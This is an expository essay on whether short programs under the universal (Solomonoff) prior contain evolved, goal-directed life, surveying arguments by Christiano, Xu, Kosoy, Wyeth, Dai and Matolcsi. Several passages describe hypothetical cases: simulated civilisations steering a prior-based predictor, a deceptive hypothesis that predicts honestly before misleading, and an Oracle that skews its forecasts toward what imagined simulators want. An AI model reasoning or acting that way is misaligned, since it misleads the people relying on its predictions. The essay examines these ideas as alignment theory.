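# Would the shortest programs contain evolved, goal-directed life?

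## The universal prior and the claim about short programs

The universal prior is a probability distribution over everything a computer program can output. It gives higher probability to outputs that shorter programs can produce. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, introduced it in 1964 as a starting point for inductive reasoning, which means predicting what comes next from what one has already seen. Many authors call it the Solomonoff prior.

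In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a few bits are enough to specify a world with fixed laws in which life evolves, pursues goals and comes to control most of what happens. If he is right, some of the shortest programs contain living beings, and the universal prior assigns a sizeable part of its weight to such programs. Christiano raised the matter because he feared that these beings could bias the predictions other people make with the prior. Mark Xu later developed this concern in an essay, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, but the premise about short programs can be judged separately.

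### How the prior weighs programs

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, given the program as a string of 0s and 1s. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) describes a version with three tapes. The machine reads its program from the first tape, always moving forward, does its calculations on the second and writes its output on the third. Suppose a fair coin decides each bit on the first tape. The universal prior probability of an output is the chance that the machine then prints it.

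One particular program of n bits comes up when n tosses all fall the right way, so its weight is 2^-n. Different programs can print the same thing, and their weights add:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts only the bits that the machine reads, and the weights of all programs together never exceed 1. According to Sterkenburg's *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, Leonid Levin first put the coin-tossing definition in this form, and Solomonoff had earlier described something very similar less precisely.

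A 20-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,048,576 and a 30-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,073,741,824, so the shorter one weighs 1,024 times as much. A difference of 20 bits makes a factor of about a million, and a difference of 100 bits makes a factor of about 10^30. But many long programs can together match a short one. If 1,024 different 30-bit programs all print the same string, together they give it as much probability as a single 20-bit program gives to its own output.

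Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, motivate the universal prior with a string of one hundred 1s. Tossing a coin for each digit yields that string with probability 2^-100, about 10^-30, the same as for any other string of that length. Yet almost anyone who saw it would suspect that a simple process had produced it. The universal prior quantifies this suspicion. If the instruction "print 1 a hundred times" takes 40 bits on the chosen machine, the string has a probability of at least 2^-40, some 10^18 times higher. The prior treats the code that generates a history as random, rather than the history itself. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes this as the step that makes learning possible, because the past would carry no information about the future if every history were equally likely, whereas random code often produces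 histories with regularities.

The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Up to a constant factor, an output's probability under the universal prior is 2 to the minus its description length, because the shortest program dominates the sum over all programs that produce it. Nobody can compute these quantities in general, because finding out whether a program will ever print the output may require running it forever, and no general method can tell in advance which programs will stop.

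The universal prior ignores a program's running time and memory use. A program that halts after a microsecond has the same weight as one of equal length that runs for 10^100 years and fills more tape than there are atoms in the galaxy. This matters a great deal for anything as slow as evolution. Levin also defined a measure that does count time, by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so that running for 2^100 steps adds 100 bits. Xu's essay notes that, under the universal prior, doing something an enormous number of times can be simpler than doing it fewer times, if the enormous number is easier to write down. The number 10^100 takes a few symbols, while a typical 30-digit number takes about 100 bits.

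### The choice of machine

All these lengths depend on which universal machine reads the tape, but the dependence is limited because any universal machine can imitate any other. With an interpreter for machine B at the front of its tape, machine A can run every program written for B. Description lengths on A therefore exceed those on B by at most the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on the output. This is the invariance theorem, which Hutter counts as the birth of the field.

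Xu imagines a version of Python in which every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. Writing a whole program this way would make it nearly ten times longer. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so a programmer can type each of the four letters of exec ten times and put the rest of the program in quotation marks at its normal length. This adds only about 40 letters, however long the program is.

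For long outputs, a constant of a few hundred bits is negligible. But the programs in question here are very short, perhaps a hundred bits or a few hundred, so the constant can be larger than the lengths being compared. The theorem guarantees only that the constant is finite. One can even rig a machine to run a chosen living world whenever the first bit is 0, and to behave like an ordinary universal machine on the remaining bits whenever the first bit is 1. This machine is still universal, and every other program is only one bit longer, yet living worlds hold at least half of the prior. So Christiano's claim has content only for machines chosen for other reasons, such as simplicity, and a good argument for it should work on several of them.

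The invariance theorem also leaves a gap because it is about outputs, while the claim is about the worlds that produce them. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* treats the laws behind a history as a hypothesis and considers how likely random code is to produce each such hypothesis. That probability does not stay within a constant factor when the machine changes.

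### Worlds on a grid

In this debate, a world is the whole history that a program computes by applying fixed laws to a starting state. The program can compute this history on its working tape and write only a small part of it to the output tape, such as occasional samples of one cell. A program contains life if life appears anywhere in what it computes, even if the output doesn't include it.

Cellular automata are the standard examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* defines them by four features: a grid of identical cells; a finite set of states, one of which each cell has at any time; a neighbourhood, the nearby cells that can affect a given cell; and a rule that determines the cell's next state from the states in its neighbourhood. Usually all cells update at once. In the simplest family worth studying, the cells lie in a row and have two states, and each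 cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of the two cells beside it. Three cells with two states each have eight possible arrangements, and the rule needs one bit for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules and eight bits specify any one of them. The rest of the program, which lays out the row and repeatedly applies the rule, is the same length for all 256.

The most famous cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which John Conway devised and Gardner (1970) popularised in *The Game of Life, Part I*. Each cell in its flat square grid is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other live cell dies. A rule of this type specifies whether a cell will be live at the next step for each count of live neighbours from 0 to 8, separately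 for live and dead cells. That makes 18 yes-or-no entries, so 18 bits are enough to pick out Conway's rule from the 262,144 of its kind.

A block, a two-by-two square of live cells, stays as it is until something hits it, because each of its cells has three live neighbours and survives, and no dead cell nearby has more than two. The glider, a pattern of five live cells, changes shape from tick to tick (a tick is one update of the grid) and returns to its original shape after four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal. The pattern travels as a wave does, without any cell moving. Other small patterns are much harder to predict. The R pentomino also has five cells, but it keeps changing for 1,103 ticks before it settles, and by then it has sent out six gliders and left a field of blocks, blinkers and other debris.

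The Game of Life is Turing-universal, which means that with the right starting pattern it can carry out any computation that any computer can. This depends on patterns such as gliders, which hold their shape as they move and so carry information from place to place. LifeWiki's *Universal computer* lists machines that people have built inside Life, including a Turing machine by Paul Rendell from 2000 and a universal computer by Paul Chapman from 2002. Universality does not require two dimensions, since Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that Rule 110, one of the 256 rules for a row of cells, is also Turing-universal.

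The universality of the Game of Life depends on a carefully chosen starting pattern, and Gardner reports that most starting patterns end up frozen or oscillating. Conway also experimented for a long time to find a rule whose populations would behave in interesting and unpredictable ways, so the Game of Life is a poor guide to what a typical short program does.

### Six steps from a short program to a large share

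"Consequentialist" is the debate's word for the beings in question. It means an agent with preferences that acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers, and has no connection here with the ethical theory of the same name. A glider is not a consequentialist, nor is a pattern that copies itself and does nothing else. Christiano's claim takes several steps to get from the first few bits to such agents, and each could fail while the others hold:

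1. A short program computes a rich world, in which structures can last, move and affect one another.
2. Replicators, patterns that make further copies of themselves, are possible under its laws.
3. Replicators arise there unaided, either from a random starting state (a soup) or from a small, exactly specified one (a seed).
4. Evolution takes some of their descendants as far as intelligence.
5. The intelligent beings have goals, and they spread until they control much of their world.
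6. Worlds where all this happens hold much of the prior's mass, the total weight of a set of programs.

Designing and running one replicator is enough to show that replicators are possible under some rule, but it gives almost no evidence about how often they arise on their own. The only known case of intelligence and goals is life on Earth, which did not evolve on a grid of two-state cells.

The claim can still hold if life arises at a low frequency, though, because the prior converts frequencies into bits. Suppose a 60-bit program sets up a large Life grid and then reads the starting state of every cell from the random tape. Each of these random starting states, or soups, is extremely improbable, but together they have a weight of 2^-60 because the tape always supplies one of them. If one soup in a thousand leads to intelligent life, those soups have a thousandth of that weight, roughly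 2^-70. A frequency of one in a thousand therefore lowers the weight as much as adding ten bits to the program, and a frequency of one in 10^30 would lower it as much as adding a hundred. This means that arguments about the origin of life and arguments about code length can be compared in bits.

### Existence and share

The claim that some short program contains evolved, goal-directed life is weaker than the claim that programs containing such life make up a large share of the prior, but people who discuss the subject easily move from the first to the second. An n-bit program guarantees only that programs of its kind have a total mass of at least 2^-n. If the shortest program containing such life is 100 bits long, that minimum is about 10^-30, far less than the mass of programs a few bits long that stop at once or print the same digit forever. Evolved life could therefore have a very small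 share of the prior even if Christiano is right about how short such programs can be.

He and Xu mean a share of some narrower set, either the programs that do anything interesting or those that fit some long stretch of data equally well. Xu calls the argument "closer to an existence claim than a for-all claim", on the grounds that one suitable universe is enough, and that it has to be simple only in comparison with the other programs that predict as well. This makes the argument easier to defend and fairly answers the objection that most simple worlds are barren. But the share still depends on the other programs in the prior. If there is one living world among a million equally long programs that compute rich and lifeless ones, living worlds hold a millionth of that group. The count can also increase the share of living worlds, since those of 120 bits could be so numerous that together they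 outweigh the single shortest one at 100.

The ratio compares the total mass of living worlds with that of lifeless worlds, and neither total is known. Finding a program that contains either kind of world adds to the known mass of that kind. But no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will eventually do, so there is no general way to find either total.

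## The case that a few bytes are enough

Christiano thinks that if a huge world with simple laws runs for a very long time, life will quite likely appear somewhere in it and, if the world is hospitable, gradually spread. The program has to contain only the laws, a starting state and a way of reading out a string. He expects these to take "only a handful of bits", though the exact number depends on the model of computation.

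A short program can run a huge grid for a very long time, because a few symbols can name an enormous number and the universal prior doesn't penalize running time. Suppose that a particular pattern in an 8 by 8 box of the Game of Life would grow into a living world if it had empty space around it. With 100 empty cells on every side, the whole patch is 208 cells square, or 43,264 cells. If a coin toss decides each cell, about one patch in 10^13,024 will match. A short program can lay out a grid with far more patches than that, so the pattern will almost certainly turn up. Nothing in the Game of Life travels faster than one cell per tick, so the empty margin protects the pattern for 100 ticks. Longer protection needs a wider margin and a bigger grid, which add only a few symbols to the program.

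So on a big enough grid, anything that can develop from a finite pattern in a finite time will develop somewhere, and the program doesn't have to describe it. But the argument doesn't show that life which starts this way will survive contact with the debris outside the margin, let alone take over the grid.

### How small the laws might be

Christiano's most specific conjecture is that Turing machines with only two to four states can probably implement rich physical worlds that are hospitable to life. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape of symbols. At each step, the symbol under the head and the machine's internal state determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it takes next. He thinks similarly simple rich worlds exist in cellular automata and in pointer machines, whose memory is a network of linked nodes instead of a tape.

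A four-state machine with one tape and two symbols has to cover eight situations, with 16 possible instructions for each. That makes 16^8 machines, so 32 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. A two-state machine needs 12 bits. If the machine also has to read random bits from one tape and write its output on another, as in the usual definition of the universal prior, each instruction must specify more. With two symbols on every tape, a two-state machine then needs about 45 bits and a four-state machine about 105.

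Christiano offered no particular machine as an example, so this remains a conjecture. Elsewhere he supposes that a few tens of bits might specify everything the argument needs, and he guesses that such worlds hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight of all programs that do anything interesting. A critic who rejects his conclusion for other reasons similarly estimated, in an exchange with him, that a world where agents with goals emerge takes about 18 bits more than the most trivial output, with a likely range of 10 to 50. Neither derived these numbers from a worked example.

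### Xu's byte budget

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu tried to add up the required program length item by item, using the Game of Life as his example world and counting in bytes of eight bits each.

| Part of the program | Bytes | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The Game of Life itself | 4 to 6 | Programs that people have written |
| A starting pattern in an 8 by 8 box | 8 | Xu's guess |
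| A way of reading out a string | about 2 | Xu's rough estimate |
| Total | about 16 | |

The figures for the rule come from code golf, where programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task. Xu lists programs of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, in different languages. A friend who wrote the 96-byte program told him that the 6-byte one holds closer to 4 bytes of information. Anyone can check the program lengths by counting characters, although somebody may yet find shorter programs. The budget doesn't separately count laying out the grid or repeating the rule forever, so those few bytes have to cover that as well.

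The starting pattern accounts for half of the total and has much less support. For reference, Xu mentions that the smallest pattern known to grow forever in the Game of Life has ten live cells, and that a 12-cell replicator exists in HighLife, a variant in which a dead cell with six live neighbours also comes alive. Endless growth matters because a pattern that stays within a fixed region has only finitely many possible arrangements, so it must eventually repeat one and then cycle forever, which rules out open-ended evolution. But endless growth and plain copying fall far short of intelligence. Xu says he is no expert and simply thinks that some pattern in an 8 by 8 box would lead to intelligent life.

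An 8 by 8 box has 64 cells, each live or dead, so 64 bits specify one pattern out of about 1.8 × 10^19. If only one of these patterns leads to intelligence, eight bytes is the right figure. If one in a thousand does, the successful patterns together have the same weight as a single pattern that takes ten bits to describe, and Xu's figure is far too high. If none does, the figure is too low by an unknown amount. People can check part of this by running such small seeds on a computer.

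To produce the output, Xu proposes an instruction that records one cell once every N ticks, where N is very large. He suggests a busy beaver number, the longest time that any program of a given small size can run before it stops. N has to be large because intelligent beings would appear late, and a program that recorded the cell at every tick would have written a very long output before anyone existed who could affect it. Xu needs this instruction because his essay is about beings who influence the output. The bare premise concerns only whether life arises, so it doesn't need these two bytes.

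Sixteen bytes, or 128 bits, give a weight of 2^-128, about 3 in 10^39. With 4 bytes for the rule instead of 6, the total is 112 bits and the weight is about 2 in 10^34. Xu then widens the estimate to between 10 and 1,000 bytes, which gives weights from about 8 in 10^25 down to about 10^-2408. He calls the Game of Life a reasonable lower bound on the number of bytes needed, but even a working program would only set an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, and nobody has shown that this program works.

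Xu calls even 1,000 bytes small because he compares it with the information in the observations that people would feed into the prior. He imagines someone using the prior for an important decision. Their observations must then include the facts that the prior exists, that the decision matters and that the prior uses one particular universal machine, which he guesses comes to at least a megabyte. By his estimate, a program that fits these observations is at least a million bytes long, so the 1,000 bytes for the living world are at most a thousandth of it. One commenter objected that the raw size of the observations is the wrong measure, since in an orderly world a much shorter program could reproduce them. Xu replied that he meant a megabyte of description length, after any such shortening, which makes the comparison sound, though the megabyte is still a guess.

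### Why Xu takes the shortest language

The four code-golf programs differ by a factor of 16 in length. Xu uses the shortest because he is estimating how strongly the inhabitants of a Game of Life world could influence the universal prior. Those who try would gain most by influencing users whose universal machine makes the Game of Life short to describe, and they can ignore everyone else. So Xu measures the length of their world's description on the machine that makes it shortest.

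This reasoning depends on what the inhabitants want and whom they choose to target. It doesn't shorten the program for a living world on a machine that somebody has already chosen. If that machine's language is the one in which the Game of Life takes 96 bytes, Xu's other two items bring the total to 106 bytes, or 848 bits, and the weight falls to about 10^-255. Programs in terse languages are usually short because common operations have one-character commands, which the interpreter carries out. On a plainer machine, the interpreter has to be counted in the program's length too.

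This weakens Xu's range less than his total, because even 106 bytes is far below 1,000. The case also doesn't require the Game of Life to have a short program on every machine. Christiano himself called it an extremely unnatural physics to get from a prior based on Turing machines. He expects each simple model of computation to have its own worlds with short programs, and those worlds need not resemble one another.

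### Evolution as a simple regularity

The 16 bytes don't describe a living thing or its genes or brain, so Xu's case depends on the world producing these itself. He expects it to, because he sees evolution as a fairly simple mathematical regularity that is likely to appear in many worlds. When things copy themselves with occasional differences, and later copies inherit those differences, the variants that leave more copies become more common. This holds whatever the things are made of, on a grid or in a cell, so no programmer has to write evolution into the laws.

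The same goes for intelligence and plans. One objection to Xu's wider argument is that a program which predicts honestly for a while and then deceives must be longer than one that simply predicts. Xu answers that nobody has to write the deception into the program, because inhabitants of the world would think of it themselves. Similarly, a chess computer's source code doesn't list the sacrifices it will make. On this view, the deception adds no bits to the program, even though it looks like the part that would need the most.

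Rule 110 is a precedent, because it is a very short rule that is Turing-universal although no one designed it to compute anything. Engineers needed a great deal of work to build the same ability into machines. Cook's proof relies on a carefully prepared starting state, though, and the regularity that Xu describes applies only once there are replicators whose copies vary and pass on their variations. Even then, a population can settle on the fastest copier and stay there.

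### One suitable world is enough

Christiano and Xu need only one suitable world, so the very large number of candidates helps their case. Suppose each of the 262,144 rules of the same type as the Game of Life had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of supporting evolved intelligence from some starting state with a short description. About 26 of them would then do so, and the chance that none did would be negligible. If the chance for each rule were one in a million, the chance that at least one did would still be nearly a quarter.

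The number of candidate worlds grows very quickly with program length. A two-state rule can also depend on exactly which neighbouring cells are live, not just how many. A cell and its eight neighbours have 512 possible arrangements, so such a rule takes 512 bits, or 64 bytes. There are about 10^154 of these rules, all well within Xu's range. If no world under 1,000 bytes produces intelligent life, then every one of these rules fails from every short starting state, and so does every other world under that length, including grids with more states or dimensions and laws that don't use a grid.

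This is the strongest part of the case, but the calculation assumes that the rules succeed or fail independently. If all two-state grids lack something that evolution needs, adding more of them doesn't help, and the search has to move to other kinds of laws. Those may need longer programs, and each extra byte divides a program's weight by 256. Finding the first living world at 100 bytes instead of 16 would lower its weight by a factor of about 10^202. The argument gives good grounds for expecting some fairly short program to contain life, but much weaker grounds for any particular length.

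### Kosoy's metacosmology

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, goes further in her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. In a story she tells there, wizards summon a highly intelligent being into a world called Bayaria. It wakes with no memories and wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid. To answer this, it develops what Kosoy calls metacosmology, the study of how possible worlds with simple laws and intelligent life are distributed, and of the minds and civilisations that arise in them. The being can't predict the details of any such world, but it can estimate some statistics across all of them. It concludes that many simple worlds contain civilisations inclined to simulate a place like Bayaria, and that it is probably in one of these simulations.

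Kosoy uses the story to argue that the danger Christiano described doesn't depend on the peculiarities of the universal prior. She thinks it can arise for any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and is clever enough to do metacosmology. But the story takes for granted that simple worlds with life are numerous and that their inhabitants are alike enough for averages over them to be informative.

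Another commenter found it hard to imagine believing any metacosmological argument with more than 95 per cent confidence. Kosoy thought this was because nobody knows metacosmology yet. She asked the commenter to imagine that it explained the precise values of some otherwise unexplained physical constants by showing that simulators would choose them. Such a success would be strong evidence for the premise as well, but nobody has achieved it.

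## The doubts, and a version that needs only our own physics

Metacosmology needs facts about simple worlds that nobody has yet, so almost every step of the premise is open to doubt. Some sceptics think a powerful world can't have short laws. Others think intelligence is too complicated or too unlikely to appear in a world with short laws. Wei Dai's version of the argument avoids many of these doubts by using the laws of our own universe instead of toy worlds.

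### What the other world must provide

Cole Wyeth, who studies idealised models of prediction, at first rejected Christiano's argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) he takes it more seriously, though he still guesses that the prior is harmless in practice. He uses the name Predictoria for the world whose inhabitants use the prior, and Adversaria for the simple world whose inhabitants try to influence them.

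Wyeth changed his mind because the universal prior gives no extra weight to observations made by a thinking being. The data might come from the inside of a star or from a dust cloud, so a program that simulates Predictoria needs extra bits to single out the one observer whose data it should print. Adversaria's inhabitants care only about beings who make decisions and would ignore the stars and the dust, so a program that simulates Adversaria gets most of this selection without extra bits. The remaining question is whether specifying Adversaria's laws takes more bits than singling out an observer in Predictoria. Wyeth doesn't know, but he no longer thinks the argument has an obvious logical flaw.

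He lists what Adversaria would have to be like. Three of his requirements bear on whether short programs contain evolved life:

- Adversaria must have a short description.
- Intelligent life must evolve there, without the program spelling it out.
- It must probably evolve fairly early.

The second requirement is that Adversaria's laws produce intelligence without extra bits in the program to specify it. If a program included a 1,000-bit definition of intelligence, it could run Predictoria's laws and use the same definition to find the observer there, so adding Adversaria would only make the program longer.

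The third requirement, which Wyeth credits to Abram Demski, is that the program specify when to start reading the inhabitants' output. A very late date may take many bits to write down. The program could instead wait until intelligent life appears, but it would again need a definition to recognise it. The bare premise avoids this problem, just as it avoids Xu's two bytes for reading out a string.

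The rest of the list is about whether Adversaria's inhabitants would influence other worlds. They would need a lot of computing power and a strong wish to do so, and they might have to coordinate with rivals in worlds they can't observe. Even then, Wyeth says, Adversaria would not drastically outweigh the alternatives.

### Whether a powerful world needs long laws

The case for the premise relies on the fact that a short program can lay out an enormous grid. One commenter objected that the inhabitants of a large world can't necessarily use much of it. In the commenter's view, the laws must become more complicated, without limit, to give inhabitants access to more computing power. The commenter put the description length of a world that could simulate ours at more than 10^(10^62).

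That figure is far too high, because a program's length doesn't grow in proportion to the work it does. A program of a few lines can count through all of the roughly 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, and a program that simulates a huge number of universes can be short for the same reason.

The point about access is harder to answer. Our universe may be infinite, but the speed of light and the expansion of space mean we can only ever reach a finite part of it. A toy world could also be vast while each civilisation in it could reach only a small region. One reply was that a short program can run every other program, but the commenter pointed out that it would take an immense time to reach any particular computation.

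So the objection mainly weakens the step in which intelligent beings gain control of much of their world. It has little effect on the earlier steps, since life evolved to intelligence on a single planet, Earth.

### Whether intelligence is simple

Another sceptic doubted that general intelligence has a short description. The only formal definition the sceptic knew of describes an agent that no computer could run. Approximations that a computer could run may be short, but the sceptic questioned whether any would also be fast enough to be useful. The one working example, a human being, looks very complicated. The functional part of human DNA holds something like 10^8 bits, and a program that wrote them all out would have a weight of at most 2^-100,000,000.

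The worry about speed doesn't apply, because the universal prior ignores running time. The worry about length also has a good reply. As in Xu's 16-byte budget, the program states only the laws and the starting state, and intelligence evolves as it runs. Mark Xu gives a similar example in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A program that outputs what a certain person types is probably shorter if it simulates the whole universe from its beginning than if it simulates the Earth alone, because the universe started in a simpler state than the Earth is in now.

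A whole can be simpler than one of its parts. A one-line program can print every string of 10^8 bits, including the functional DNA of everyone who has ever lived, although most of those strings have no description much shorter than themselves. But a genome does nothing in a printed list; it has to be in a body, in a world where bodies work. The reply therefore succeeds only if evolution under short laws produces intelligence, which several eminent biologists thought very unlikely even under our own laws.

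### Intelligence as an accident

In a 1995 passage quoted in PBS's *Is Intelligent Life Inevitable?*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr starts from 30 million living species and an average species lifetime of about 100,000 years. He infers that there have been billions of species since life began, perhaps as many as 50 billion, and says only one achieved "the kind of intelligence needed to establish a civilization". Mayr and Sagan (1996), a printed debate about the search for signals from other civilisations, includes Mayr's list of eight conditions for the search to succeed. The first is that life originates repeatedly, and another is that it adapts towards high intelligence. According to the website Counterbalance, Mayr considered at least six of the eight highly improbable.

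The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson had already made a similar case in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964). He concluded, as quoted on David Darling's website, "If the causal chain had been different, Homo sapiens would not exist." Simpson saw that this did not rule out quite different beings of comparable intelligence, which he called humanoids in a broader sense. He thought nobody could be certain whether such beings would evolve on planets with other histories, but he was pessimistic.

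In *The SETI Debate*, the astronomer Carl Sagan replied that every technical civilisation would share its planet's history with tens of billions of other species and would have an enormous number of unlikely events behind it. Its members might also pride themselves on being the only intelligent beings in the universe. The improbability of our own path is therefore weak evidence about how many other paths lead to intelligence.

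Sagan's reply answers Simpson's remark about Homo sapiens well, because Christiano's claim doesn't require humans. It answers Mayr less well, because he counted lineages that never reached our kind of intelligence by any path. But one success in 50 billion species, or about 36 bits, is a rate per species, and all 50 billion attempts happened on Earth without anyone having to specify which would succeed. Mayr's count gives no rate per planet, because we have only one planet to look at.

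The premise could hold even if intelligence evolved on very few planets, because a few more symbols in the program can make the world big enough to compensate. To deny that intelligence appears, a sceptic has to argue that short laws make it impossible. Mayr and Simpson didn't argue this, because they were writing about life under our physics. Extreme rarity would be a bigger problem for the claim about control, since each civilisation would begin in an almost entirely lifeless world and have to spread across enormous distances.

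### Our own laws with another starting state

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about decision theory, proposed the version that doesn't need a toy world, and *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes it in full. Dai supposes that Predictoria and Adversaria have the same laws of physics and differ only in their starting states. Adversaria's civilisation has colonised its universe and runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. For simplicity, each simulation is a full-scale physical copy with hidden nanobots that can interfere at important moments.

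The argument then compares two description lengths. K stands for description length, P for the shared laws, and a vertical bar means "given":

Real Predictoria: K(P) + K(Predictoria's starting state | P) + K(location of the planet | the rest)

Simulated Predictoria: K(P) + K(Adversaria's starting state | P) + K(location of the simulation | the rest)

K(P) is the same in both lines, so the simulation's total is larger only if Adversaria's starting state or the simulation's location takes more bits to specify. Dai expects the totals to be close. The civilisation, its computers and its plans add no bits, because they develop from the starting state under the shared laws.

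Human history now replaces much of the earlier guesswork. We know that these laws allow lasting structures, replicators, evolution as far as intelligence, and beings who pursue goals. Doubts about whether a two-state grid could support all this don't matter, and neither does the complexity of the human brain. But our existence shows only that intelligence is possible under these laws, not that it is common, because any being who asks the question will find that its own laws allow intelligence, even if they rarely produce it.

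Dai's argument next requires civilisations to spread through their universe, but history has no example of this, since humans dominate one planet at most. It also requires a fair proportion of the civilisations that reach our stage to develop the technology for such simulations and want to use it. He thinks each of these could run enough simulations to more than make up for the civilisations that don't.

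This version mainly gives up brevity. K(P) cancels when Dai compares two worlds with the same laws, but not when we ask what share of the whole prior such worlds hold. If our laws and a suitable starting state take 300 bits, their weight is about 5 × 10^-91. A 128-bit toy world, which would fit Xu's budget, would have about 6 × 10^51 times that weight, with or without life. If our physics is the shortest that supports intelligence, the premise holds as a claim that worlds with intelligent life exist in the prior, but it is very doubtful as a claim that they hold a large share of it.

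It also leaves us uncertain whether a program can compute the world at all. A cellular automaton is computable by definition, but nobody knows whether the true laws of our universe are. Dai assumes a deterministic universe that doesn't branch, whereas quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for what we observe. A program for our world might need to read random bits as it goes or compute every possible outcome.

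### Doing without simple worlds

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, goes further and says he thinks the universal prior is not "particularly load-bearing" in Christiano's argument. In his story, humanity asks a superintelligent Oracle, a machine that only makes honest predictions, whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or accept its unfair demands. The Oracle reasons that simulations of such a turning point probably outnumber the real one, so it is probably in a simulation. It works out what the simulators are likely to want and predicts that they will make the humans' president approve of surrender. The humans accept the demands and lose territory.

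These simulators need a lot of computing power, which they could have in a large universe with laws like ours. In a footnote, Matolcsi asks whether civilisations can emerge in very simple Turing machines and calls the question "basically irrelevant", because the argument can use universes similar to ours instead. The question may well be irrelevant to the danger facing someone who relies on an Oracle. But an argument that works without the premise about short programs provides no evidence for that premise.

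Description length also comes back into Matolcsi's version if the universe is infinite. There are then infinitely many simulated and infinitely many real turning points, and it makes no sense to say there are more of one than the other. He accepts that they have to be weighted somehow, and for lack of a better idea he uses description length, although he finds it "wacky" to weight moments within a universe this way. It then matters again how short the programs for living worlds are.

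### The points in dispute

The premise now turns on nine questions:

1. How many short programs do anything complex?
2. Do simple laws, such as those of the Game of Life, allow replicators?
3. Do replicators arise there without a designer?
4. How much computation does evolution need to reach intelligence, and does that matter to a prior that ignores running time?
5. Would evolved intelligent beings have goals and take control of their world?
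6. How many bits do life-permitting laws and constants take?
7. How many bits does the starting state take, and would observers formed by chance outnumber evolved ones?
8. How is weight divided inside a program that runs every other program?
9. What share of the prior do worlds with evolved, goal-directed life hold?

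## How many short programs do anything complex

Researchers have counted how many programs do anything complex in a few small families by running or analysing every member. They did not look for life, but their counts quantify the first step of the premise, that a short program can compute a rich world. The share of complex programs in each family can be converted into bits, as can the frequency of life in random soups.

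### Rows of cells

In the early 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram began studying cellular automata, starting with the 256 rules for a row of two-state cells, which he called elementary. Many of these rules are equivalent, because swapping left and right in a rule only mirrors its histories, and swapping the two states only reverses the states in them. The first swap leaves 64 rules unchanged, the second leaves 16 unchanged, and doing both leaves 16 unchanged. The number of distinct rules is therefore (256 + 64 + 16 + 16) / 4 = 88.

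Wolfram sorted rules by what they do from a random starting state, in which each cell has an even chance of being live. Eppstein (2009), in *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata*, describes his four classes as follows:

- Class I: all cells end up in the same state.
- Class II: the cells settle into scattered patterns that stay still or oscillate.
- Class III: the chaos of the starting state goes on indefinitely.
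- Class IV: everything else, including rules whose patterns interact in complex ways, as in the Game of Life.

*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025), a machine-learning paper, lists Rules 54, 62, 106 and 110 as examples of Class IV among the 256 rules. With their mirror images and negatives, they make 14 rules, about one in 18. But other lists leave out Rule 62, and only Rule 110 and its three equivalents, one in 64 of the rules, have been proved universal.

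Eppstein, a computer scientist, thinks the classes are a poor guide to which rules are interesting. They can't be used to predict a rule's behaviour, because people classify a rule by watching it run. The borders between classes are partly a matter of taste, and for some automata there may be no procedure that can determine the class. The Game of Life belongs in Class II if every cell in an infinite random grid eventually repeats itself forever, and nobody has proved that this doesn't happen. Another rule, with births on three or five live neighbours and survival on two, three or six, looks like Class III from random starts, yet people have built many complex patterns in it.

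This last objection matters most here because Wolfram's classes describe how random starts develop at a scale people can watch, while the case for the premise relies on far bigger grids.

### Rules like the Game of Life

Eppstein replaced the classes with the question of whether some finite pattern can escape every box drawn around it, which often has a provable answer. If none can, no finite seed can lead to open-ended evolution.

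Eppstein set aside the rules in which a dead cell with no live neighbours comes alive, since any finite pattern would become infinite at once. That leaves 131,072 of the 262,144 rules. In 98,304 of these, births occur with one or two live neighbours, and a single live cell or a two-by-two block then spreads without end. In another 16,384, births need at least four live neighbours. A dead cell just outside a box touches at most three cells inside it, so no pattern can spread beyond its box. The remaining 16,384 rules have births with three live neighbours but not with one or two, as Life does. Eppstein's searches found spaceships, patterns that travel and recover their shape as the glider does, in 10,736 of them. He proved that patterns can't grow in 64 others and left 5,584 undecided.

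So at least 83 per cent of the 131,072 rules allow unlimited growth, but growth is a weak requirement. Under a rule with births on one neighbour, a single cell grows into a pattern whose corners move outwards at the maximum speed, and nothing can stop them. Eppstein suggests looking for rules in which some patterns grow and others die out, because these are likely to have spaceships.

Cohen (2026), in *Rule-table structure of life-like cellular automata*, applied a stricter test to all 262,144 rules. A rule passed if some pattern that starts within a three-by-three box travels and repeats within 16 ticks. Only 424 rules passed, all with births on three neighbours and none with births on two. Part of the gap between 424 and Eppstein's 10,736 comes from the size of the box. Among rules with the same neighbour counts for birth and survival, none passed Cohen's test, but 36 have a glider that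 starts in a four-by-four box and 40 have one that starts in a five-by-five box.

Cohen then screened a group of uncatalogued rules for behaviour like Life's and found 24 with a similarly rich mixture of patterns. All were variants of Life or HighLife whose tables differ from the originals only for neighbour counts that never came up in the runs. The result comes from a single-author preprint, but it suggests that enthusiasts have already found most of the rules of this type that look like Life from a random start. The variants also give Life slightly more weight in the universal prior, because the weights of programs that produce the same history add up.

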